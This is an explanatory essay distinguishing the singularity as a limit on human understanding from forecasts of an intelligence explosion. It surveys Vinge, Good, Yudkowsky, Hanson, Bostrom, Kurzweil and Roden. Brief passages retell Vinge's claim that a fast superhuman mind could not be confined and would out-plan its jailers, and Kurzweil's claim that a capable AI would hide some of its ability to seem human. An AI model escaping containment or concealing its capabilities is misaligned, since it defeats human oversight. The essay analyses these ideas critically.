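# The technological singularity as a claim about the limits of thought, and how it differs from forecasts of an intelligence explosion

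## What does "the singularity" mean, and where did the word come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history. Most writers place it at the moment when machines, or altered human beings, become more intelligent than any person now living. They agree that life would be enormously different afterward, but not about what makes this point special. Some mean the speed of the change, since machines that can improve machines would become more capable faster and faster. Others mean that human beings, as they are now, cannot work out what would come after it. Both ideas go by the same name, so people who argue about "the singularity" are often arguing about different things.

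### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function loses the regular behaviour it has nearby. For example, 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. But a singularity need not involve infinity. The function |x|, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, equals zero at zero, but its graph has a sharp corner there. The slope jumps from −1 to +1 at the corner, so the function has no slope at that point.

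In physics, singularities are a prediction of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in spacetime, either in its geometry or in some other basic physical structure. Physicists have struggled to define it more exactly. The most widely accepted approach looks for paths on which an observer would travel for a finite time by their own watch and then run out of spacetime. Lumen Learning's *Black Holes* gives the textbook picture, in which matter at the centre of a black hole reaches infinite density in zero volume. Many physicists take such predictions as a sign that the theory has failed, not as a description of anything real.

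A black hole's event horizon is different from its singularity. The horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing, not even light, can escape, so nobody outside can see what happens within. The known laws of physics still hold at the boundary, and an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would cross it without noticing. Roger Penrose's theorem of 1965 showed that collapsing matter leads to paths that stop short, but physicists need a further argument to establish that a horizon surrounds them.

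The two images suggest different things about history. If the future contains a singularity, our theories stop working there, whereas if it lies behind a horizon, our theories may still hold and the future may make perfect sense to anyone living in it, but we are badly placed to see it. An essay from the Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking on how prediction fails at the singularity. Much of the writing on technology uses the image of a singularity but describes a horizon.

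### From von Neumann to Vinge

The link between singular points and failed prediction is older than relativity. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell used "singular point" for a position like the top of a ridge between two valleys, where an imperceptible nudge decides which valley one ends up in. He was writing about small causes with large effects, not about progress.

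The earliest use that histories of the technological idea usually cite is a second-hand report of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in the form we know.

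That is one sentence in a 49-page obituary, and Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. It comes straight after von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science, so the topic was how human life and interests change. It does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata. The plainest reading is that life would change beyond recognition. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for an isolated singular point near which a function takes almost every possible value, however small the neighbourhood. On the next page Ulam remarks that von Neumann forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not. Mathematicians cannot carry that method through a singular point, so the two remarks together could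 suggest that the singularity is where von Neumann's own forecasting would fail, but Ulam does not connect them.

The idea of runaway machine intelligence has a separate origin in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which does not use the word "singularity". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

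Good's machine is close to what writers now call superintelligence: a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual task. The loop in his argument, in which AI does the research that improves AI, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. He was not gloomy about the prospect, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. He does not suggest in the famous passage that people would be unable to understand what came next.

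That suggestion came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview, partly reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge dated the phrase "technological singularity" to a panel discussion in 1982. In a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He expected the change that followed to be as "impenetrable" as the middle of a black hole, and the world to become impossible for people to understand. He also complained that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

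Ten years later, Vinge made the idea famous in a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described four ways that minds greater than ours might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence might well be easier.

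The first three routes depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his date for the event on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within the next thirty, so Vinge gave fixed dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, about four years of that window remain. Vinge also allowed that the event might never happen. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If so, hardware progress would level off and nothing would ever "wake up".

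Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good in 1993, but differed from each. He thought von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argued, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In the 2001 interview Vinge granted that von Neumann too had foreseen an unknowable situation, but this credits von Neumann with more than Ulam's sentence supports, since it is about affairs that could not continue and does not mention knowledge. Vinge thought Good had recognized the runaway growth of machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

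The 1993 talk therefore contains both ideas. It predicts that greater minds would drive faster progress, including the creation of still greater minds on a still shorter time scale, which is Good's intelligence explosion. It also describes science-fiction writers who had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", which is a limit on thought. Because the wall hides what lies behind it, it is much more like a black hole's event horizon than the singularity at its centre.

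In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. In his reply, *Singularity*, Vinge reduced the claim to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither point is about speed, and "less understandable" is much milder than "impenetrable".

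Speed became a separate question, discussed in terms of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, contrasted a soft takeoff, which would last years and might have no agreed beginning or end, with a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He also explained the choice of the word "singularity" in those slides. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before.

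### One word, several claims

Other writers used the word differently from Vinge. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools and attributed to each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
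| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will be different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman mind would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and ability surges to superintelligence before physical limits stop it | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

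The figure of one in the last row is a threshold, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more of the same size, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If each leads to 1.1, the chain keeps growing until something external limits it.

The three core claims are compatible. Someone can believe that change is speeding up, that smarter minds will make the world strange, and that those minds will make still smarter ones. The strong versions contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict a figure for 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, the forecaster can't make this prediction, because it requires outguessing a greater mind. If the strong explosion claim is true, the figure will be wrong, because progress will outpace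 the old trend once the researchers run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Yudkowsky's example covers only these two conflicts, but the strong event-horizon and explosion claims also contradict each other, because anyone who says superhuman minds will improve themselves until they reach physical limits is predicting what superhuman minds will do.

Yudkowsky identified the event-horizon thesis as the original meaning of "singularity", which is right for the word as Vinge used it. But the strong form of the thesis goes further than Vinge did in 1998, and the label replaces his term with "event horizon", which physicists distinguish from a singularity.

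Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of the term. Besides those in the table, they include a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and infinite progress in a finite time. Another, nearly the reverse of the popular idea, is the moment of fastest change, after which progress slows down. Sandberg found hardly anyone who believes in literally infinite progress, and complained that critics who take the word mathematically dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Some growth equations do reach infinity on a definite date, but that is a property of the equations. Sandberg went on to model only the meanings that concern growth, which is understandable because a limit on human understanding can't be put into an equation. The literature as a whole has also leaned towards growth.

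*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), by Amnon Eden, Eric Steinhart and two co-authors, names superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity as the elements common to different versions of the singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that any such thing will happen, adapts these to a quantity, its accelerating growth, and a resulting break in human history. Neither definition requires the break to be hard to understand. A historian could call the arrival of farming a discontinuity and still explain it well.

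The word Vinge had used for a limit on understanding also came to mean Good's intelligence explosion. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* that the explosion was now often known by that name. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used "intelligence explosion" instead, saying that people had used "singularity" in too many senses and that it had gathered techno-utopian associations. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, also calls the usage inconsistent and reports that AI alignment researchers no longer use the term much.

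The word "singularity" is used for two main claims. The limit thesis holds that the arrival of greater-than-human minds marks a limit to what humans can think about the future. It doesn't specify when those minds will arrive or how fast machine intelligence will grow. The intelligence explosion is the claim that machine intelligence will rise rapidly because smarter systems are better at building still smarter ones. Many people who expect an explosion also think they can estimate when it will begin. Someone could accept the explosion and its estimated date, and still expect to describe the world after it in some detail.

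## What exactly is said to lie beyond human thought?

Vinge's 1993 talk contains the fullest case for the limit thesis, though he scattered the argument among forecasts and research proposals. The argument starts from a problem faced by writers of "hard" science fiction like himself, who work out in detail what technology might do and then set a story in that world. They had once been able to place their grandest inventions, such as galactic empires, millions of years in the future. Vinge reported that careful extrapolation now took them to the unknowable much sooner. Even an empire spanning one solar system seemed to belong to posthumans, successors of present humans who would no longer be human in their capacities or way of life.

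Vinge explained this by comparing people with animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can try things out first in a mental model of the world, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond the lower animals.

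The argument so far concerns only speed, and Vinge saw that speed would not be enough. He distinguished two kinds of greater mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge argued that nobody could keep such a machine confined, and compared it to a person locked at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the jailers' time, so the prisoner could spend years planning an escape before they had finished a conversation. Vinge also guessed that such a machine would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at a million times human speed is more than 57,000 years of thought.

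Strongly superhuman minds would differ from human minds in kind, not only in speed. Vinge asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no, and he thought people would compare to strongly superhuman minds roughly as dogs compare to people.

Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he named as a central feature the ability to communicate at many different bandwidths (rates of passing information), some far higher than speech or writing allows. Such minds could copy parts of themselves and merge with one another, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame depends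 on minds being separate and unchanging, with only limited communication between them. For example, if a mind copied itself, the copy committed a fraud, and the two then merged, it would not be clear from our ideas of guilt whom to punish.

Vinge gave the tidiest version of the argument much later, in the interview *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, and he would probably enjoy himself. Nobody could do the same for a goldfish. Past inventions had consequences that nobody expected but that people could understand afterwards, like Twain. Creating minds greater than ours would put us in the goldfish's place. In steps, the argument runs like this:

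1. Technology will fairly soon produce minds greater than any human mind.
2. Those minds will drive most of what happens afterwards.
3. At least some of them will be strongly superhuman, so they will differ from us in kind as well as in speed.
4. A mind cannot understand what a mind of a higher kind does, as a goldfish cannot understand people.
5. So people, as they are now, will not be able to understand what happens afterwards.

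The first three steps are about technology and history. Step 4 introduces the limit on thought, based on the comparison with animals. Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to" when describing what would follow the event.

### Unpredictable, unconceived, unthinkable

Words like "unknowable" can refer to at least three claims of increasing strength. The future is unpredictable if we can list the possibilities but cannot tell which will happen. It is unconceived if it contains possibilities that nobody has thought of but that people would understand if someone explained them. It is unthinkable if it contains possibilities that no unaltered human mind could grasp, however good the explanation.

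A farmer in England in 1300 could not predict whether wheat would cost more the next spring. But he could list the possible answers (more, less, or about the same), and he had every concept he needed to think about the question.

If he were asked to list everything that might ever affect the price of wheat, he would mention weather, war, disease and perhaps a king who puts less silver in the penny. He would not mention a central bank, a public institution that steers prices by raising or lowering the cost of borrowing, because the first ones were more than three centuries away. Central banks are unconceived for him. But he knows what a debt is, and he can see that a lender who charges more will find fewer borrowers. A patient teacher could then show him that people who borrow less spend less, and that sellers who find fewer buyers cannot raise their prices so fast. After perhaps a week, he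 could work out for himself what the bank should do when prices jump.

A chimpanzee can learn to swap a token for a piece of fruit, but no amount of teaching could enable it to understand interest rates or think about central banks.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. The farmer's bad forecast of the wheat price does not show that his list of causes is missing anything, and a gap in the list does not show that he could not understand the missing item, which in fact he could. Even a failed lesson proves little, since the teacher may be poor or the lesson too short. To show that a mind cannot think something, one has to show that every possible explanation would fail. We are confident that chimpanzees cannot understand central banks because we understand central banks and know a good deal about chimpanzees, but nobody can test the human race in this way.

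A mind can also predict an event quite well when it cannot think about the event's causes. A chimpanzee in a zoo can learn that the keeper brings food at ten every morning, even though it will never understand the institutions behind the keeper's wages and the zoo's loans.

Vinge moved between the three claims rather than steadily softening his position. In Kelly's (1995) interview, *Singular Visionary*, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. By 1998 he was defending "qualitatively less understandable", and the 2005 slides use the phrase "intrinsically less knowable/predictable", which combines two different claims. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) returned to a strong claim, that events beyond the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this makes long-term thinking impractical, almost by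 definition, if the singularity happens.

### What the comparisons support

The wall that the novelists met is evidence for the two weaker claims. A novelist has to commit to particulars, such as who governs and what people want, and can fail at that while knowing plenty about what physics allows in general. Nobody had yet imagined a convincing world beyond the wall, so such a world was unconceived. The novelists' difficulty does not show whether readers would understand such a world if someone described it.

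The example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers gives even less support to the claim that something lies beyond human thought. Vinge was sure that the prisoner would get out, which is itself a prediction. The jailers could not predict how, and perhaps had never conceived of the method. But each step of the plan is a human thought, which the prisoner could explain to another person. Nobody has time to read the notes from 57,000 years of thinking, but that is a practical difficulty, and a summary would help.

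The dog is the only one of Vinge's 1993 examples that bears on the unthinkable. It shows that, for dogs, extra time does not always make up for a lack of ability. Applying this to people requires assuming that they too are stuck at their level, and history suggests that people differ from dogs in this respect. Seven centuries after the farmer's time, his descendants run central banks with brains much like his, because people write things down and teach one another. A thousand years of human living produced insights that nobody had at the start. There may be other insights that it could never produce, but the dog example does not settle whether such insights exist.

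Vinge presented merging minds as the feature that makes the new era alien, yet anyone can follow the description. People had not conceived of such minds before they began to write about them, but now they have. Moral concepts that assume one lasting self per body would no longer work, though Vinge saw "glimmerings" of a replacement, such as rules that would separate self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

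Vinge went further in a short 1996 essay attached to his replies to Hanson's commentators. He looked for models in bacteria, which pass genes to one another across what we call species, and in business corporations, which merge, split up and inherit the knowledge of failed rivals. He pictured a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that combine to work on a hard problem and later break up into smaller "souls". He called this a "possible flavor of unknowability". Being such a creature is hard to imagine, but the description is quite easy to understand.

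### The 1998 exchange

The thirteen people who answered Hanson's invitation to criticise Vinge's idea mostly accepted that minds greater than ours were possible. Vinge remarked that people in earlier conversations had usually doubted that machines could reach even human level. The thirteen critics complained most often about unknowability.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and argued that a prediction need not be certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996 nobody knew the result, but Bill Clinton was clearly much more likely to win than Bob Dole. Nielsen argued that we can likewise already say that some futures are very unlikely, whoever lives in them. Signals faster than light would make it possible to send messages into the past, so they are probably impossible. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state,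 using only facts that had been familiar since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal that people could state and objectively check might be attainable. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are not attainable. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies, which are already hard to forecast.

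The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it a mistake to make unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. If nobody could know anything about the world afterwards, nobody could tell what any present action would do, so nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good outcome. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such agents competed, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. And if the makers of a superintelligence managed to give it the values they intended, those values would tell us roughly where the world was heading, much as a novice can expect a chess champion to win without foreseeing the moves. Bostrom said this last prediction depends on the makers avoiding a serious mistake. He also granted that something would remain out of reach, since we might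 know that a superintelligence had arranged the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible and still have no idea what that pleasure would feel like.

Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it seems incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas humans have general language. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. On this view, people already have a general system. The best account of some future mind might need concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that no one could explain those concepts to us. He allowed that one person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already build and run systems that none of their members fully understands. He thought the future becomes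 gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no absolute barrier.

The argument is strong against the goldfish comparison, but being able to express a very wide range of claims may not be enough to understand them all. There is also a published debate over whether some facts could lie outside the concepts a human mind can form.

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only considerations that inclined him the other way. Several of these depended on guesses about what superhumans would be like, especially analogies with distributed computer systems. He still leaned towards the strong claim and called the mild one "still very credible", but said he had found Hanson's kind of view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human being, but would receive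 extraordinarily good intuitions from an enormous unconscious organisation beneath it. Something similar happens to people on a smaller scale, since most of us cannot say where a good idea came from. We could then understand what such a creature wanted and decided, but not how it came to be right so often.

In the open discussion that followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, the programmer Hal Finney supposed that we really would be like insects beside posthumans, and asked how badly insects do. A butterfly's picture of the world includes large animals to avoid, and some of those are people with nets, so the picture works at its own level of detail. Lice and cockroaches thrive on human beings without understanding anything about them. Finney concluded that we might predict a few simple things about posthumans and miss nearly everything that mattered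 to them. That is a serious reply to "completely unknowable", but it is not very comforting, because a butterfly's picture of the world leaves out dangers such as pesticide.

Hanson had complained that "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for clever people, and had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others to stop speculating. Vinge did not quite do so, but he said that if the transition were slow, speculation about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". Hanson soon accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and found little to object to in "qualitatively less understandable". Later in the discussion, though, he complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. The complaint was fair, because "qualitatively less understandable" would be true even if the future merely took longer to explain than the past did. The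 phrase does not commit Vinge to the claim that anything lies beyond human thought.

### Whose limit is it, and does it move?

Vinge consistently applied the limit to people as they are now. At a conference in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that the transition would be perfectly clear to anyone who took part in it, and that he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge retold the story for decades, including in the 2008 conversation published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). There he said he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people, but that this might be a moot point if people became smarter on the way. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) allowed that for people who were growing smarter, the event might be as "transparent and navigable" as earlier technological revolutions. According to the 2005 slides, amplifying human intelligence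 could therefore let researchers keep up as the runaway approaches, even if it did not slow the runaway.

An enhanced person might not remain the same person, a problem Vinge had already raised with Kelly. A thimbleful of dark dye turns a bathtub of water blue and leaves a trace in a swimming pool, but it disappears in the Atlantic. A person who grew a million times greater might be lost in the same way. Vinge told another interviewer that he understood the fertilised egg he grew from as well as it had ever understood itself, but that it would not understand him. So enhancement does not refute the limit thesis for unaltered minds, and people who use it to get past the limit may no longer be themselves.

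Whether the limit has a fixed position depends on which of the three claims is meant. Vinge places his wall at the arrival of greater-than-human minds, which he dated to between 2005 and 2030, so people get closer to it as time passes. The unpredictable recedes like an ordinary horizon as we move toward it, because next year's news settles some of this year's questions. The unconceived also shrinks a little each time someone thinks of a new possibility.

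In 2010, Vinge was asked whether people knew any more about the world after the singularity than they had in 1993. He said no, because the top players would have intelligence beyond ours. That reason repeats step 4 of the argument and is not something anyone had discovered since 1993. He thought people might know more about the period leading up to the singularity.

Of the things said to lie beyond human thought, only the unthinkable does not change over time. If there are things that no human mind could grasp, a farmer in 1300 could not have grasped them either. Greater minds would not create this limit, but they would be the first beings to act on what lies beyond it, which would give humans a reason to notice it.

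Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity". A horizon implies an observer, and different observers reach it at different points. He thought that most people had already passed theirs, since they could no longer follow what was shaping their world. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which Vinge called the most courageous fictional attempt to walk into the singularity, is similarly gradual. It runs from the 2010s to the 2070s, and according to Vinge, Stross said that by the end he was no longer seriously claiming to describe what such a world would be like.

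By 2010 Vinge had found a second precedent besides the rise of humankind. This was the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. He thought the coming era could see as much variety and change within decades, but he left open whether many kinds of mind would appear or whether the first to arrive would block the rest. He also wondered what would happen to superhumans that still thought in human-like ways. The possibility he found most alien was "Digital Gaia", a mind made of all the networked microprocessors in the world's objects. If such different minds did appear together, an unaltered person might understand what some of them were doing but be unable to make sense of the others.

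## How have transhumanist and posthumanist philosophers stated the claim?

Vinge argued that people would understand greater minds no better than a goldfish understands us, but he said little about what a posthuman would be or what people should do about the prospect. Philosophers have taken up both questions. Transhumanists want people to use technology to outgrow their biological limits, so for them the limit thesis describes the present human condition and gives people a reason to change it. Other writers ask whether our descendants could stop being human, and do not assume that this would be an improvement.

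### Bostrom's space of possible lives

Nick Bostrom stated the transhumanist version of the limit in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), five years after his criticism of Vinge. He argues that a chimpanzee lacks the brainpower to understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships, and he sees no reason to think that humans are any less limited by their biology. He imagines a space of all the ways of living, thinking and feeling that the laws of physics allow. Present-day humans can reach only a tiny part of it. Posthumans could reach much more, and some of what they found there might be extremely valuable.

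Bostrom compares the limit he has in mind to our inability to picture a sphere in 200 dimensions, or to read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. He does not suppose that posthumans would think in ways no computer could reproduce, or that they would have concepts no finite sentence of ours could express.

Neither example is unthinkable in the strict sense. Three numbers fix a point in ordinary space, and 200 numbers fix a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Shrinking a ball there to 95% of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 0.00004, so more than 99.99% of the volume lies in the outermost twentieth of the radius. Nobody can picture this, but anyone who follows the arithmetic can know it. Some human being wrote each book in the library and others can understand it, and the only difficulty is that there are too many. Bostrom's main claim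 is therefore that we could not imagine posthuman life from the inside, which leaves open how much we could know about it from the outside.

He also makes the stronger suggestion that philosophers may have failed to settle the great questions because humans are not clever enough, and that our theories may be versions of the truth simplified to fit a human brain. He offers this only as a possibility, and slow progress in philosophy has other possible explanations. For example, some of the questions may be badly posed, in which case a cleverer mind would do no better at answering them.

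If people cannot imagine posthuman life, it is hard to see why they should want it. Bostrom answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Someone who has never heard music has no desire to play the cello, but playing it is already a value for them if full acquaintance would make them want to have that desire. In the same way, goods that only posthumans can enjoy might be values for us now, and pursuing them would not mean giving up our own values for alien ones.

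Lewis's test is hard to apply to the lives most unlike ours. It depends on what you would want after full acquaintance, and perhaps only a posthuman could be fully acquainted with a posthuman life. Bostrom grants that some posthumans might differ so much from us that no human being could become one and still be the same person. The test applies to nobody in those cases. He thinks that many enhancements would not go so far, since people already survive large changes such as getting an education, and adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than losing them does. He therefore recommends exploring the posthuman realm in careful steps, so that people can learn which parts of themselves they would be willing to give up.

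Rubin (2009), a critic of transhumanism, objects that familiar aims might come to mean something we cannot now comprehend, and that transhumanists cover up their ignorance with a belief in diversity that is consistent with human extinction. The charge about extinction does not fit Bostrom's essay well. He says that people must avoid extinction at any cost, and that killing the present population and replacing it with similar people would be gravely wrong. He also wants everyone to have the chance to become posthuman, and notes that about 150,000 people die every day without that chance. But the charge of ignorance has some force. When Bostrom illustrates what posthumans might gain, he mostly extends goods we already know, as when he wonders what Beethoven might have become with a much longer life. That example gives us a reason to want more years, but it tells us little about the rest of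 the space of possible modes of being.

### Kurzweil's horizon

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agrees that there is a horizon and expects people to cross it. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He also addresses the limit thesis. He writes that some would say we cannot comprehend the singularity, and so cannot make complete sense of what lies past its event horizon. He has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past it, because people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life on the other side.

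Kurzweil argues that growth rates would become extremely steep but stay finite, and would look like a break in history only to "unenhanced biological humanity." Other people would merge with their technology, at first through microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain, and would become more intelligent as the world became more complicated. Vinge had heard the same idea from Moravec and treated it as a possible escape for some people, whereas for Kurzweil it is the course he expects events to take.

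In one of his calculations, scientists who were a million times more intelligent than today's and worked a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so speed alone accounts for the whole century. The calculation therefore covers only Vinge's weak superhumanity, which would remove the part of the limit that comes from the speed of thought.

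Kurzweil's most important claim about what follows the singularity is that the new intelligence will still represent human civilization, and that future machines will be human even if they are not biological. He defines human beings as the species that inherently seeks to go beyond its limits. Almost anything people built that kept improving itself would meet this definition, so his claim is very likely to be true but gives little information about what these machines would do or feel.

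The chapter ends with an imaginary conversation that contains a larger concession than the argument does. Molly, a woman from 2004, worries that the machines will keep her happy and uninformed. George, an artificial mind from 2048, replies that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, which turns out to mean becoming enhanced. He says he will be devoted to her even if she would rather stay as she is. If she refused enhancement, she would be in roughly the position Vinge assigned to the human race, except that the machines would be kind.

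In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend so radical a change "with our current level of intelligence". He adds that we will improve our minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens. He expects that by 2029 AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in text like a person. He also predicts that people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that this will have extended their minds many millions of times over by 2045. He does not claim to know with confidence what life will be like after that.

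These dates leave a gap. Kurzweil says that an AI able to pass his test would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields, so it would have to hide some of its ability to seem human. People would then share the world with such machines before anyone had a connected brain. The gap might be short, but his reply to the limit thesis depends on the brain technology arriving soon enough to keep it short. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that joining brains to the cloud would require breakthroughs in neuroscience that remain speculative. Progress in AI alone does not answer that objection. If machines improve on schedule and the connections come late, everyone will be in Molly's position, including those who would have chosen otherwise.

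### Roden's disconnection thesis

Bostrom and Kurzweil both describe posthumans as beings with more of what people value. The philosopher David Roden thinks this assumes too much. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) defends what he calls speculative posthumanism, the claim that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through technical alteration. This leaves open whether it will happen and whether it would be good, so the claim is weaker than Vinge's forecast and easier to believe. Natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including us, and nothing about our period of history suggests that the process has finished.

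A posthuman need not have more of any human capacity. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, imagines people who think together in a shared virtual medium that does not consist of symbols. Small differences in handwriting do not change which letter a mark is, but in this medium every slight variation would change the meaning, so it would contain no separate words. The computer scientist Brian MacLennan has argued that such systems could have their own equivalent of grammar. People who used one for long enough might stop needing language, and lose with it the ability to have thoughts like "Lima is in Peru". It would be hard to say whether this was an enhancement, because they would have lost one central human capacity and gained another for which we have no name.

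Roden starts from a broad idea of the human so that he can define the posthuman without ranking capacities. People have always depended on culture and technology as well as their brains. We can multiply large numbers because we learn written methods and inherit a system of numerals. Dairy farming favoured genes that let adults digest milk, so farmers unwittingly changed their descendants' bodies. Roden calls the whole network of people, languages, cities, institutions and tools the Wide Human. Something belongs to this network as long as it depends on it to keep functioning and contributes to it in some degree. By this test a pet, a mobile phone and a toothbrush are all "wide humans".

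A wide human descendant is anything that a technically mediated process produces from some part of the network or from an earlier wide human descendant. Under the disconnection thesis, such a descendant is posthuman if technical alteration has taken it out of the network, or if it descends from something that left in this way. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden 2018) later restricts the thesis to agents, since otherwise a wrecked ship or a discarded phone would count as posthuman once it had lost its use.

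Roden's thesis concerns independence and Vinge's concerns intelligence, so an event could be a singularity in one sense and not in the other. Suppose a superintelligent program runs in a data centre where people supply the electricity, replace broken chips and use the answers. By Roden's definition it still belongs to the human network, however little its users understand it. Now suppose a colony of simple robots on the sea floor mines its own materials, repairs and copies itself, and is no use to anybody. The colony has disconnected, even if its members are no more intelligent than crabs. Roden thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to break away, but does not rule it out.

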